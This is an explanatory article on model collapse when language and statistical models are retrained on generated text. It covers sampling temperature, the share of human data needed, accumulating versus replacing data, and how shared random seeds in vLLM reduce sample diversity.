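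Smoothing can't restore the right frequencies, though. Suppose one sentence in a corpus gives the year a village got its first school, and that sentence is missing from the next corpus. A model can propose plausible years by generalising from other villages, but it can't recover the correct one. The model also gives some probability to statements that no human ever wrote. Smoothing therefore preserves grammar and new combinations of familiar words better than isolated facts.

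Pretrained weights provide another protection. Many experiments fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset, so each generation starts from weights that already contain what the model learned from human text. Replacing the fine-tuning data with model text leaves that knowledge partly intact. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues reported only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models. A loop that trains every generation from scratch lacks this protection and more closely matches the calculations above.

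### What sampling temperature adds

According to Xie and Hu, degradation can appear after only a few generations. Sampling error would rarely distort common features of the text that quickly, so other errors must contribute, including one that the developer can control.

Most systems let the user set a temperature, which makes generated text more or less random. If a model has learned the probability $p_i$ for word *i*, it generates that word at temperature *T* with probability

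$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature *T* = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. A lower temperature shifts probability towards words that are already likely, and a higher one moves all the probabilities closer together. Developers often lower the temperature because unlikely words are more often mistakes.

In a replacement loop, each generation learns the altered probabilities and alters them again. The table gives the frequency of "tea" when it starts at 70% and every corpus is infinitely large, so there is no sampling error.

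| Generations of sampling | *T* = 0.8 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.3% | 70% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 70% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 70% | 52.3% |

After ten generations at a temperature of 0.8, "coffee" has fallen from 30% to about 0.04%. A larger corpus wouldn't prevent this decline. The direction of the change is also predictable, whereas random variation in finite samples sometimes raises the minority word's share.

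*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a slower loop, in which new samples are added to the existing data instead of replacing them. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data closely. At temperatures below 1, a few outputs come to dominate and most become very rare. Above 1, some outputs may keep a probability near zero, while the rest become about equally likely. In both cases, the information in the original dataset is lost, however large that dataset was.

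At a temperature of exactly 1, the result depends on the training errors. If they average to zero, the distribution drifts only a limited distance, and a larger initial dataset makes the drift smaller. But a small consistent error can accumulate over generations, just as the effect of a temperature other than 1 does. Marchi and colleagues think the case of limited drift is especially unlikely on the public web, where anyone who generates text may choose a different temperature. In a strict replacement loop, finite samples would remove the tail of the distribution even if training were perfect and the temperature were 1.

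### Experiments with language models

In the best-known experiment, from the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. They then trained the next generation on these continuations, which together were the same size as the original dataset. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

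They measured perplexity, another way to express the cross-entropy loss, on human-written test articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the human articles. The reported degradation from training on generated text was "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the first model scored 34, later models presumably scored between 54 and 62, an increase in loss of 0.7 to 0.9 bits per token. Performance clearly declined, but these models still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the human data, the decline was minor.

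Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as expected if the tail of the distribution was disappearing. But they also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have written. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the first model continued with a confused paragraph about churches, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

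Repetition is a common fault in generated text, and such lists suggest that the models got stuck in it, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Shumailov and colleagues tested this by penalising repeated phrases during generation, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

Several design choices make the size of the decline hard to interpret. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. Like a very low temperature, this removes unlikely text from the first generation onwards, whatever the sample size. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of finite samples and a strong preference for probable text. Two other choices worked against collapse. The researchers always took the prompts from the human articles, and they selected the base model for later generations by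 its score on human text.

The same year that paper first appeared, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, studied how this kind of training affects the variety of the language. They used a larger model from the same family, OPT-350M, and ran six rounds of fine-tuning, each starting from a new copy of the pretrained model. They tested it on summarising news articles (306,522 training examples), completing scientific abstracts (40,512) and writing stories.

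To measure diversity of vocabulary, they used measures such as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. For meaning, they converted sentences into vectors and calculated how far apart the vectors were. For grammar, they compared diagrams of which words in a sentence depend on which others. Diversity fell consistently over the rounds, and especially sharply in tasks that demanded more creativity. That fits the counting model, in which every context loses the same fraction of its diversity per generation, because a news summary allows fewer choices than a story and so has less diversity to lose.

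One example is an abstract about a system for translating between Chinese and Japanese. Given the title and opening sentence, the first fine-tuned model generated text saying that the team had worked on Chinese–English, Japanese–English and German–English. A model trained on this text would learn a false fact from a plausible sentence. Because the sentence is fluent, a measure of text quality might not detect the error.

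Briesch and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using text whose correctness a computer can check. Their dataset contained 10,000 different logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)", all of which evaluate to True. They trained a model with about 10.6 million parameters from scratch, sampled 10,000 expressions from it at a temperature of 0.8, and trained a new model on those. They repeated this process for 50 generations.

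Almost all the expressions remained grammatical. The first model made logical errors, and about 20% fewer of its expressions were true than in the original data. Correctness then improved, and by generation 6 every expression was true. Meanwhile, diversity fell steeply. Briesch and colleagues measured it by the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one expression into another. By generation 39, the model produced the same expression every time.

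Counting distinct expressions would have given a late warning. The count stayed stable until about generation 10, although the expressions were already becoming more alike. It then dropped to about 400 by generation 15 and to fewer than ten by generation 21.

The loop seems to have improved correctness by removing whatever was in the minority, which had little to do with logic. In shorter experiments with five runs each, Briesch and colleagues also started from data that contained only false expressions. The share of false expressions fell by about 20% at first and then rose until every expression was false. When they started with equal numbers of true and false expressions, two runs stayed balanced for ten generations, two moved towards True and one towards False. If most of the starting data are correct, removing the minority removes mistakes, but also rare correct answers.

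Finite samples can't explain how quickly this loop collapsed. If a model only counted whole expressions, the lower bound from Seddik and colleagues would put the expected time until one expression remained at 10,000 generations or more. Briesch and colleagues saw this happen in 39. The sampling temperature of 0.8 could explain the speed on its own. If the temperature acted on whole expressions, an expression that started out 0.1% more likely than another would be about 400 times as likely after 39 generations. This estimate is rough, because the real process applies the temperature one token at a time and includes training errors. All of their runs used the same temperature, so the results can't separate the causes. In other loops, some of the fast collapse comes from reusing random seeds.

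The main 50-generation results also come from one run per setting, with a tiny model and a vocabulary of only a few symbols. Briesch and colleagues expected larger models to lose diversity too, but said these models might behave differently.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common errors in research on language models and security, applied the loop to program code, training ten generations of models, each on its immediate predecessor's code. The researchers then measured how well the base model, fine-tuned on the original dataset, could predict each generation's output. Its perplexity rose from one generation to the next and became more variable. They couldn't rule out that the base model's original training had included some of the dataset.

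The whole distribution of generated code shifted towards code that was harder for the base model to predict, whereas in the Wikipedia experiment much of the text became easier for the first model to predict and only part of it became stranger. The reason for the difference is unclear because the studies used different material and different models. Falling perplexity on generated text therefore can't serve as a general test for collapse, since perplexity would fall if a model had narrowed to a few safe phrases but rise if it had accumulated errors.

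## How much human-written text keeps the loop stable

In their Wikipedia experiment, Shumailov and colleagues found that performance declined only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the human data. A short calculation shows why such a small share limits the decline and which errors it leaves uncorrected.

### A fixed share of fresh human text

Suppose that people write a fraction *a* of every generation's corpus and the previous model generates the rest. In the two-word language, let the error be the gap between the model's probability of "tea" and the human 0.7. Fresh human text has no error on average, so the mixture carries over only a fraction 1 − *a* of the old error. Sampling a finite corpus then adds new noise with variance *v*. The variance of the error therefore changes from one generation to the next as

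$$V_{t+1}=(1-a)^2V_t+v$$

and it settles where the two sides balance:

$$V=\frac{v}{1-(1-a)^2}$$

With 10% human text the variance settles at about 5.3*v*, and with 1% at about 50*v*. This settled value grows without limit as the human share *a* approaches zero. With no human text the variance never settles, because every generation adds another *v*.

For a corpus of 10,000 words, *v* is 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000, so an estimate of how often "tea" appears, based on one human sample, is typically off by 0.46 percentage points. The typical error settles at 1.05 points in the loop with 10% human text and at 3.2 points in the loop with 1%.

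The number of human words matters more than their share of the corpus. If the corpus has *N* words, the settled variance is 0.21 / (*Na*(2 − *a*)), the same as for a single sample of *Na*(2 − *a*) human words. When *a* is small, that is almost twice the number of fresh human words per generation. With 1,000 human words among 10,000, the loop is as accurate as a model trained on 1,900 human words. With ten times as much model text and the same 1,000 human words, the equivalent sample is still only about 2,000. The loop does a little better than a model trained only on its own generation's human text, because the model text carries information from earlier human text. A developer who had saved all the human text from ten generations would do better still.

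All this assumes that the noise averages to zero. If every generation pushes the probability in the same direction by an amount *b*, the error settles at *b*/*a*, however large the corpus. With 10% human text, that is ten times *b*.

### Keeping all the earlier text

In an accumulation loop, the developer keeps the original human text and adds each model's output to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares accumulation with replacement in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* input features. The first model learns its weights from *T* examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, and these answers, with new noise added, become the next batch of data.

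Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that under replacement the expected squared error after *n* generations is *cn*, where *c* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation it is

$$c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;<\;c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The squares come from averaging. Because every batch has the same inputs, fitting all the batches together gives the average of the weights that each batch would give alone. Let $w_n$ be that average after *n* batches. Model *n* generates the next batch, so that batch alone would give $w_n$ plus some new noise $e_{n+1}$. The new average is

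$$w_{n+1}=\frac{n\,w_n+(w_n+e_{n+1})}{n+1}=w_n+\frac{e_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

Noise from batch *i* therefore shifts the weights by only 1/*i* of its size and contributes 1/*i*² of its variance. The sum of these variance factors, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
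| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest model's batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| A growing corpus, all from the latest model | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Every batch so far, only the first one human | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Every batch so far, all human | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The growing corpus from the latest model has the same number of examples as the accumulated one, yet its error rises without limit, roughly as the logarithm of *n*. Keeping the error bounded therefore requires keeping the old text. Error is still lower in the all-human row, because more human data would have corrected the first model's error and accumulation never does.

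Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found that the same sum appears when the model is a bell curve. When data accumulate, with *n* new samples per generation, the expected variance falls towards a fraction sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*) of the original. With 100 samples per generation, the total loss is 1.6%, very close to π²/6 divided by 100. If each generation's 100 samples replaced the previous ones instead, half the expected variance would be lost in 69 generations.

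### Errors that point the same way

A consistent bias doesn't cancel over many generations the way random noise does. If every generation adds the same bias *b*, accumulating data reduces the effect of generation *i*'s bias to *b*/*i*. The total bias is then *b*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, though very slowly.

Accumulating data slows the drift caused by sampling temperature but doesn't stop it. At a temperature of 0.8, the replacement loop took "tea" from 70% to 99.96% in ten rounds. With accumulation and equal batches, "tea" reaches only 79% after ten rounds and needs about a hundred to reach 90%. It still gets to 100% in the end, which agrees with the 2024 "heat death" proof that accumulated loops degenerate at temperatures other than 1. That proof doesn't conflict with the π²/6 bound, because the errors in the regression model have no preferred direction, while a temperature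 of 0.8 favors the more common word in every round.

Kazdan and colleagues found a similar case in kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. Sampling from the bumps blurs the data slightly more with each generation. In theory the loss grows without limit even under accumulation, though they call the rate "glacial". A developer can keep the loss bounded by narrowing the bumps as data accumulate.

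The slow growth depends on each generation adding the same amount of data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an image experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which models deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated, apparently only when each generation added twice as much model output as the whole pool already contained. The latest model then supplies two thirds of every new corpus, so the weight of its biases stays constant across generations instead of shrinking as 1/*i*.

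Bias also increases how much data a replacement loop needs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which each estimate is biased by one over the square root of the sample size. The final error stays controlled if the sample size in generation *t* grows faster than *t*², but not if it grows as a power of *t* between 1 and 2. Without the bias, any power above 1 would be enough.

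### Accumulation in language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 to 126 million parameters, from scratch. The original data were TinyStories, 470 million tokens of children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" text was probably more uniform than human writing. Each generation of models produced a new dataset the same size as the original.

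For the 9-million-parameter model, the loss on held-out stories was 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth generation, it was 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. When the training set grew at the same rate but came entirely from the latest model, the loss was 2.18. At a temperature of 0.3, the loss under replacement rose to 5.82 in the fourth generation and 9.85 in the tenth, while under accumulation it again fell slightly, to 1.75. The larger models followed the same pattern at temperature 1.

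The loss fell under accumulation, but that doesn't show that the model text taught the later models anything new. Each first-generation model had trained on its data only once, and later models in the accumulation loop trained for more steps because they had more text. Another run, on a fifth of the stories, suggests how much the extra training mattered. One pass over that fifth gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three times as much model text over three generations lowered the loss to 2.28, while training on the original fifth three times lowered it to 1.99.

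Kazdan and colleagues tested accumulation by fine-tuning Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. Loss on the original kind of data rose when new data replaced the old, but stayed stable when the data accumulated.

In a further experiment, all the text stayed in a pool, but each model trained on a random sample of constant size, so later models no longer had the advantage of longer training. Loss rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it often levelled off. A plausible reason is that each model's sampling noise affects that model in full but still enters the pool with a shrinking weight. The plateau was observed over a limited number of generations, so it is weaker evidence than a proof.

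### When the human share goes to zero

After *n* generations of accumulation, only 1/*n* of the corpus is human. If stability required some minimum share, accumulation would have to fail eventually.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject that requirement as too strong, although they are pessimistic about models improving themselves by imitation. In their model, each generation's distribution is a weighted average of an outside source *P*, with weight $\alpha_t$, and the previous distribution $Q_t$. The gap between the model and the source after *t* generations is then

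$$Q_t-P=(Q_0-P)\prod_{s=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha_s)$$

The gap disappears if the outside weights add up to infinity, even if the weights themselves tend to zero. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave 1/(*t* + 1) of the original gap, which tends to zero. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and the gap shrinks only towards half its original size.

Zenil and colleagues add a condition for finite samples. If the sample size multiplied by $\alpha_t$ also grows without limit, the random error disappears too. This product is the number of outside examples in each generation, which also determined the error in the loop with a fixed human share.

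An accumulation loop meets neither condition. No new human text enters after the first generation, so $\alpha_t$ is zero from then on, whatever share the old human text still has. The error still stays bounded because the loop keeps its old samples, so new noise enters at 1/*i* strength. Zenil and colleagues' model draws its whole sample afresh each time, so new noise enters at full strength. Their conditions also make the error vanish, which is a stronger result than Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, which shows only that the error stays below a fixed limit.

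Accumulation can also prevent collapse outside linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum likelihood estimation with accumulation avoids collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per generation needs to grow only very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The paper also constructs models that violate those assumptions and collapse arbitrarily quickly under accumulation, even though they would learn well from enough real data. These models are artificial, and nobody has shown whether a large neural network would behave like them or like the models covered by the proof.

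### One outside example per generation

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; a version appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) suggests that very little human data may be enough to prevent collapse. It studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes coin flips, the Poisson distribution for counts and the Ising model of magnets. In each generation, the developer fits the model to *M* samples from its predecessor and *m* samples from an outside source *q*. Maximum likelihood leads to collapse when *m* = 0, but may not when *m* = 1, however large *M* is.

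When *M* is large, the parameters θ wander, and over many generations the density with which they visit each value is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of model samples. A model close to collapse gives almost no probability to some of what the outside source produces, so its divergence from the source is huge, and such states are rare under the formula. In the two-word language, even if "coffee" has vanished from the model's output, the human word will sooner or later be "coffee", and the next model can generate it again.

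A loop that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. For the two-word language, the formula gives "tea" an average probability of 0.7 with variance 0.21/(2*m* + 1). With one human word per generation, the typical error is 26 percentage points, and the probability of "coffee" is below 1% about 8% of the time. With 100 human words per generation, the typical error falls to 3.2 points, the same as in the earlier loop with 1% human text among 10,000 words.

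Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a prior, meaning a built-in preference for some parameter values, can prevent collapse without outside data, but not always. In their Poisson example, a model with only a prior still ended up predicting zero every time, whereas outside data stopped this. A prior also pulls the model towards the values its designer chose, which may be far from the true ones.

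King's College London's press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says one data point is enough "in all cases". This means one new data point in every generation. In the 2025 paper, however, the result depends on the model, the prior and the outside source. The paper also notes that large neural networks work in a very different regime, with far more parameters than the theory assumes. The press release mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a small type of neural network, but leaves larger networks for future tests.

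### A guaranteed ratio of human to model text

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, ask how many human examples a developer must add for each model example. Old data stay in the pool, and every generation adds both kinds in a constant ratio μ. After many generations, the model's distribution θ approximately follows

$$\dot\theta=\tau(\theta)-\theta+\mu(\theta_0-\theta)+\varepsilon$$

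Here $\theta_0$ is the human distribution, τ is the effect of sampling temperature and ε is training error. The temperature term pushes the model away from what it has learned, and the human text pulls it back.

An earlier guarantee from the same line of work used Euclidean distance, which is misleading when there are many possible outcomes. For example, two models with a 50,000-word vocabulary might each spread their probability evenly over a different half of the words. Their Euclidean distance would be less than 0.01, even though they have no words in common. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher–Rao distance, which is at its maximum for such a pair regardless of vocabulary size.

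They prove that a high enough ratio of human to model text brings the model close to a stable equilibrium and keeps it there. For *n* outcomes and temperature *T*, their condition implies a ratio above 2*n*²/*T*. With 50,000 words and a temperature of 1, this is more than five billion human words for every model word.

The theorem shows that the ratio is sufficient, not that a lower one fails, although Marchi and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement. The figure of five billion comes from their method of proof. At a temperature of 1, sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the first two terms of the equation cancel. Any positive ratio then pulls the model towards the human distribution, and a training error of at most η per word leaves a final error of at most η/μ.

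The theorem's equation also shows that a loop can be stable and still badly wrong. In the two-word language at a temperature of 0.8, the theorem requires about 28 human words per model word. With only one human word for every nine model words, the equation still settles at a single value, but that value is a 94.5% probability of "tea". With equal amounts of human and model text, it is 74.8%. The theorem therefore offers no usable recipe for training a language model.

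### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four phenomena that researchers have given that name: error that grows without limit, output that narrows to one or a few types, output that becomes uniformly random, and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. Schaeffer, who worked on both accumulation papers, returned to the confusion over definitions with other colleagues in 2025.

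Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models on a fixed real dataset plus accumulating synthetic images, and concluded in 2023 that the real data only delayed an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the graph of those results and saw the error levelling off at a fairly low value, which they count as avoiding collapse. Under both interpretations, the later models were worse than the first.

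A stricter standard is that the model should be no worse than it would have been without the model text, and even a little of that text can be too much to meet it. Dohmatob and colleagues took the most pessimistic position in *Strong Model Collapse*. According to Xie and Hu's summary of the research, even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and larger models tend to amplify it.

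The two-word language shows how a small share of model text can cause a lasting error. Suppose 1% of a corpus comes from a model that writes "tea" 80% of the time. The best successor gives "tea" a probability of 0.701, and adding more data in the same proportions won't bring it back to 0.7. The excess loss is only about three millionths of a bit per word. Still, deleting the model text is better once the corpus has more than about 2,600 words. In a smaller corpus, keeping it helps because the extra words reduce random error by more than they add in bias.

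Kazdan and colleagues found that a suitable amount of synthetic data lowered the loss on real test data when real data were scarce, but that synthetic data raised the loss when real data were plentiful. No single safe percentage of real data can therefore apply to both situations.

In *Regurgitative Training*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024) applied the stricter standard to a commercial model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to translate German into English, using either human translations from the European Parliament or translations by GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Human translations gave better results, and training on even a fraction of them beat training on model translations alone. Adding more model translations soon stopped helping and sometimes made the results worse. Choosing the best ones, or mixing several models' output, recovered some of the loss but never all of it in fine-tuning.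 The study covered one round of training with models that are now old, so it shows the immediate harm from imitating a weaker translator but is weak evidence about a loop.

Preserving the tails of the distribution is a separate standard, and models can fail it while still scoring well on average. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated generated images of faces in the training data, the error rose slowly and the images still varied in major features such as gender. But the models seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. They still had some knowledge of glasses, because they could reconstruct a face with glasses when given one.

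Jangjoo and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much fresh human text is needed to preserve rare phrases. If a phrase has frequency *p* in human writing and each generation includes *m* human phrases, the model's probability for it clusters near zero when 2*mp* is less than 1. Two human words per generation are enough to prevent this for "coffee". A phrase with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 needs more than 5,000 human phrases per generation, and a phrase ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

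## When generated samples are not independent of one another

The calculations so far treat each sample as an independent draw from the current model. But generated texts can depend on one another, and a corpus of dependent texts contains less information than an equally large corpus of independent ones.

### Effective sample size

Suppose that a developer uses *n* generated words to estimate how often a model writes "tea", and that every pair of words has the same correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the words vary independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always match. If one word has variance σ², the average of *n* words has variance

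$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The extra term appears because each word shares some of its error with the *n* − 1 others, and averaging can't remove a shared error. An independent sample would be equally informative if its size were

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the correlation *r* between any two samples is 0.01, 2,100 samples carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Generating more text hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here.

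In the counting model of a replacement loop, the effective size *n*<sub>eff</sub> replaces *n* exactly. Correlation multiplies the probability that two samples differ by 1 − *r*, so each generation keeps a fraction (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *r*) of the previous generation's diversity, which equals 1 − 1/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. With 2,100 samples per generation, diversity halves in about 1,455 generations if the samples are independent, and in about 66 if their correlation is 0.01.

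This assumes that each generation's shared errors are unrelated to those of the generation before. If the same error recurs in every generation, the total error grows much faster. Over nine generations, unrelated errors of similar size typically add up to three times the size of a single error, while identical errors add up to nine times that size.

### How one seed links a whole batch

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that a common way of generating text can produce both kinds of dependence. They studied vLLM, a program that runs a trained language model and answers many requests at once. vLLM computes its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed so they can repeat an experiment.

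vLLM chooses each token by a kind of race. For every token *v* in the vocabulary, it draws a random number $q_v$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, then outputs the token with the largest ratio $p_v/q_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. This is a correct way to sample. The inverse ratio, $q_v/p_v$, behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_v$, and the chance that this event happens before all the others is exactly $p_v$.

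When a user sends vLLM a batch of prompts with one seed for all of them, the outputs are not independent of one another. vLLM gives each request its own random-number generator but starts every generator from that seed, so all the requests get the same random draws at each token position. Each output, taken alone, is still a correct sample from the model, so as long as the model is unchanged, the fault can be detected only by comparing outputs.

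A token with a very small draw has an advantage in every request at once. If its probability is *p* and its draw is *x*, it wins with probability

$$w_x(p)=\exp\left(-\frac{x(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

averaged over the other tokens' draws. A token with a probability of 0.1 and a draw of 0.01 wins in 91% of requests. Averaged over all possible values of *x*, the formula gives *p* again, so the token's overall frequency is right even though its frequency at any one position may be far off.

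Liu and Han also calculate the variance that a shared draw causes when a token has the same probability in every request. Their result implies a correlation of (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*) between requests. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the correlation is 0.47, and 2,100 samples give about as much information as two independent ones. Real prompts differ, so a token seldom has the same probability in all of them, and the dependence is weaker but still easy to see. At one position, the language model StableLM-2-1.6B wrote the token for "in" in 262 of 800 unrelated texts, though the token's frequency at other positions predicted about five.

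### Four ways to set the seed

To find out what this does over generations, Liu and Han ran replacement loops on eight open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a filter discarded short or internally repetitive texts. Liu and Han then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 2,100 of the remaining texts, so only text passed from one generation to the next. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct, using 800 of the texts.

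They compared four seed rules. The table gives diversity before the loop and after three generations for the two models they tested under every rule.

| Seed rule | Same draws for every request | Same draws in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One seed, replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One seed, new each generation | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
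| A seed per request, replayed | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A seed per request, new each generation | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Diversity falls quickly only when the random draws are the same across requests and across generations. In seven of the eight models, from five families, it fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 when all requests shared one seed that was replayed each generation. It stayed at or above 0.98 in all seven when every request had its own new seed. The eighth model, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost little diversity under either rule.

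Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens that won. If the next generation meets the same draws, those tokens win again in more requests, and the next round of fine-tuning raises them further. In Liu and Han's simplified model of this feedback, a token gains whenever its draw satisfies

$$x<\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

A token with probability 0.1 becomes more likely if its draw is below 0.256, while one with probability 0.001 needs a draw below 0.007. This limit rises with the token's probability *p*, so if every generation reuses the same draws, *p* keeps moving in the direction it first moved. If each generation uses new draws, the gains and losses average to zero.

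The texts show the same pattern. In the StableLM-2-1.6B loop with a replayed seed, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts before any fine-tuning, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. The phrase came from the random numbers and was not in any of the prompts.

Using a new shared seed in each generation slows this process but does not stop it, because the whole batch still shares that generation's draws. Liu and Han followed three such loops to generation 8. In StableLM-3B, "British Army Chief General" grew from 3% of texts in generation 4 to 15% in generation 8, and in Minitron-4B one phrase reached 30%. A separate seed for each request avoids the problem, as does leaving the seed unset in vLLM.

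Correcting the seed afterwards doesn't fully undo the damage. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed for the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model from the replayed loop, diversity recovered from 0.15 to 0.82. But the phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of the new ones, so the model had learned it. The loss of diversity can also spread from part of a batch to the rest. In one StableLM-3B loop, only 30% of requests used the replayed seed. By generation 3, diversity among those requests had fallen to 0.37, while diversity among the others was still 0.98. By generation 5, after the model had trained on the repeated phrases, diversity among the others had fallen to 0.83.

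### What the seed doesn't explain

Some models deteriorated even without shared random draws. With a new seed for every request, Granite-3.3-2B produced disconnected words by generation 2, and by generation 3, 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols. Two Qwen models also drifted into word lists and changes of language. The nonsense differed from text to text, so all three models scored as highly diverse on the count of four-word sequences. The other five drifted slowly, which is consistent with the gradual accumulation of error that theory predicts. Their perplexity, measured with a separate model (GPT-2-large), increased by amounts ranging from a third to a rough doubling.

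The replayed seed also had no noticeable effect at a temperature of 0.7. Both StableLM models lost diversity slowly over six generations, at about the same rate whether or not their requests shared draws. Liu and Han suggest that a lower temperature leaves fewer tokens with a moderate probability in many unrelated contexts, and those are the tokens that a shared draw can spread through a batch. Developers often generate text at temperatures below 1, so the fault may be less common in practice than the main experiment implies.

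The evidence for the basic contrast is strong, because changing only the seed rule changed the result in seven models. The details are less certain because *Break Step* is a new preprint, most of its conditions were run only once, and all of them use small models with one fine-tuning recipe. Nobody knows why some models are more vulnerable. If all models responded equally to fine-tuning, the simplified model would predict that diversity falls fastest where a shared seed makes the initial texts most alike. But in a test with 13 models, those whose initial texts shared the most openings tended to keep the most diversity.

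### Which earlier results this affects

Kazdan and colleagues found that the loss of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model stayed stable when data accumulated. Liu and Han examined the same project's sampling script and three datasets it released from runs with the 27-billion-parameter version. The script sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time, all with the same seed, and requests 64 continuations of each. When Liu and Han ran this call with a stand-in model, the 4,096 outputs contained only 64 distinct texts, each repeated 64 times.

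One of the released datasets has 12,531 rows but only 907 distinct texts, and three quarters of the rows are texts that occur 54 to 60 times. Two rows picked at random have the same text about 0.37% of the time. Using that figure as the correlation gives an effective sample size of about 260. The recount doesn't show which copies the seed caused, which the model would have written anyway, or how much the copies changed the published results. Liu and Han didn't recount the data from the 2-billion-parameter model. If those runs had the same fault, the damage from replacing old data may be overstated, and the stability seen when data accumulate would have held under a harder test than intended.

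Replayed draws can't explain the decline in the Wikipedia experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, because it generated text with beam search, which makes no random draws. They also seem an unlikely cause of the collapse that Briesch and colleagues saw in logical expressions. If every expression started from the same empty prompt, sharing one set of draws across the batch would have made them all identical immediately, but the number of distinct expressions stayed stable for about ten generations. Liu and Han did not check which other published cases of fast collapse used a replayed seed.

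The mathematical results describe loops with independent samples, so an experiment that replays a random seed neither undermines nor tests them. Replaying the seed turns random error into a consistent bias, which can keep growing even when old data stay in the corpus.

### Pooling text from several models

A shared seed can make separate models produce similar text, because models with the same token numbering get the same random draw for each token. At the position where StableLM-2-1.6B produced "in" 262 times, two other models with the same numbering produced it 281 and 268 times. Of two models with different numbering, one produced it once and the other twice. In separate loops, "La County Public" spread through the output of both StableLM-2-1.6B and SmolLM3-3B, although neither trained on the other's text.

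Models can also affect one another through generated text published on the web. Mixing text from several models helps less when their errors are more similar. If *K* models contribute equally and their errors have correlation ρ, the pool is as accurate as one written by *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) models with unrelated errors. For example, ten models with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 models with unrelated errors.

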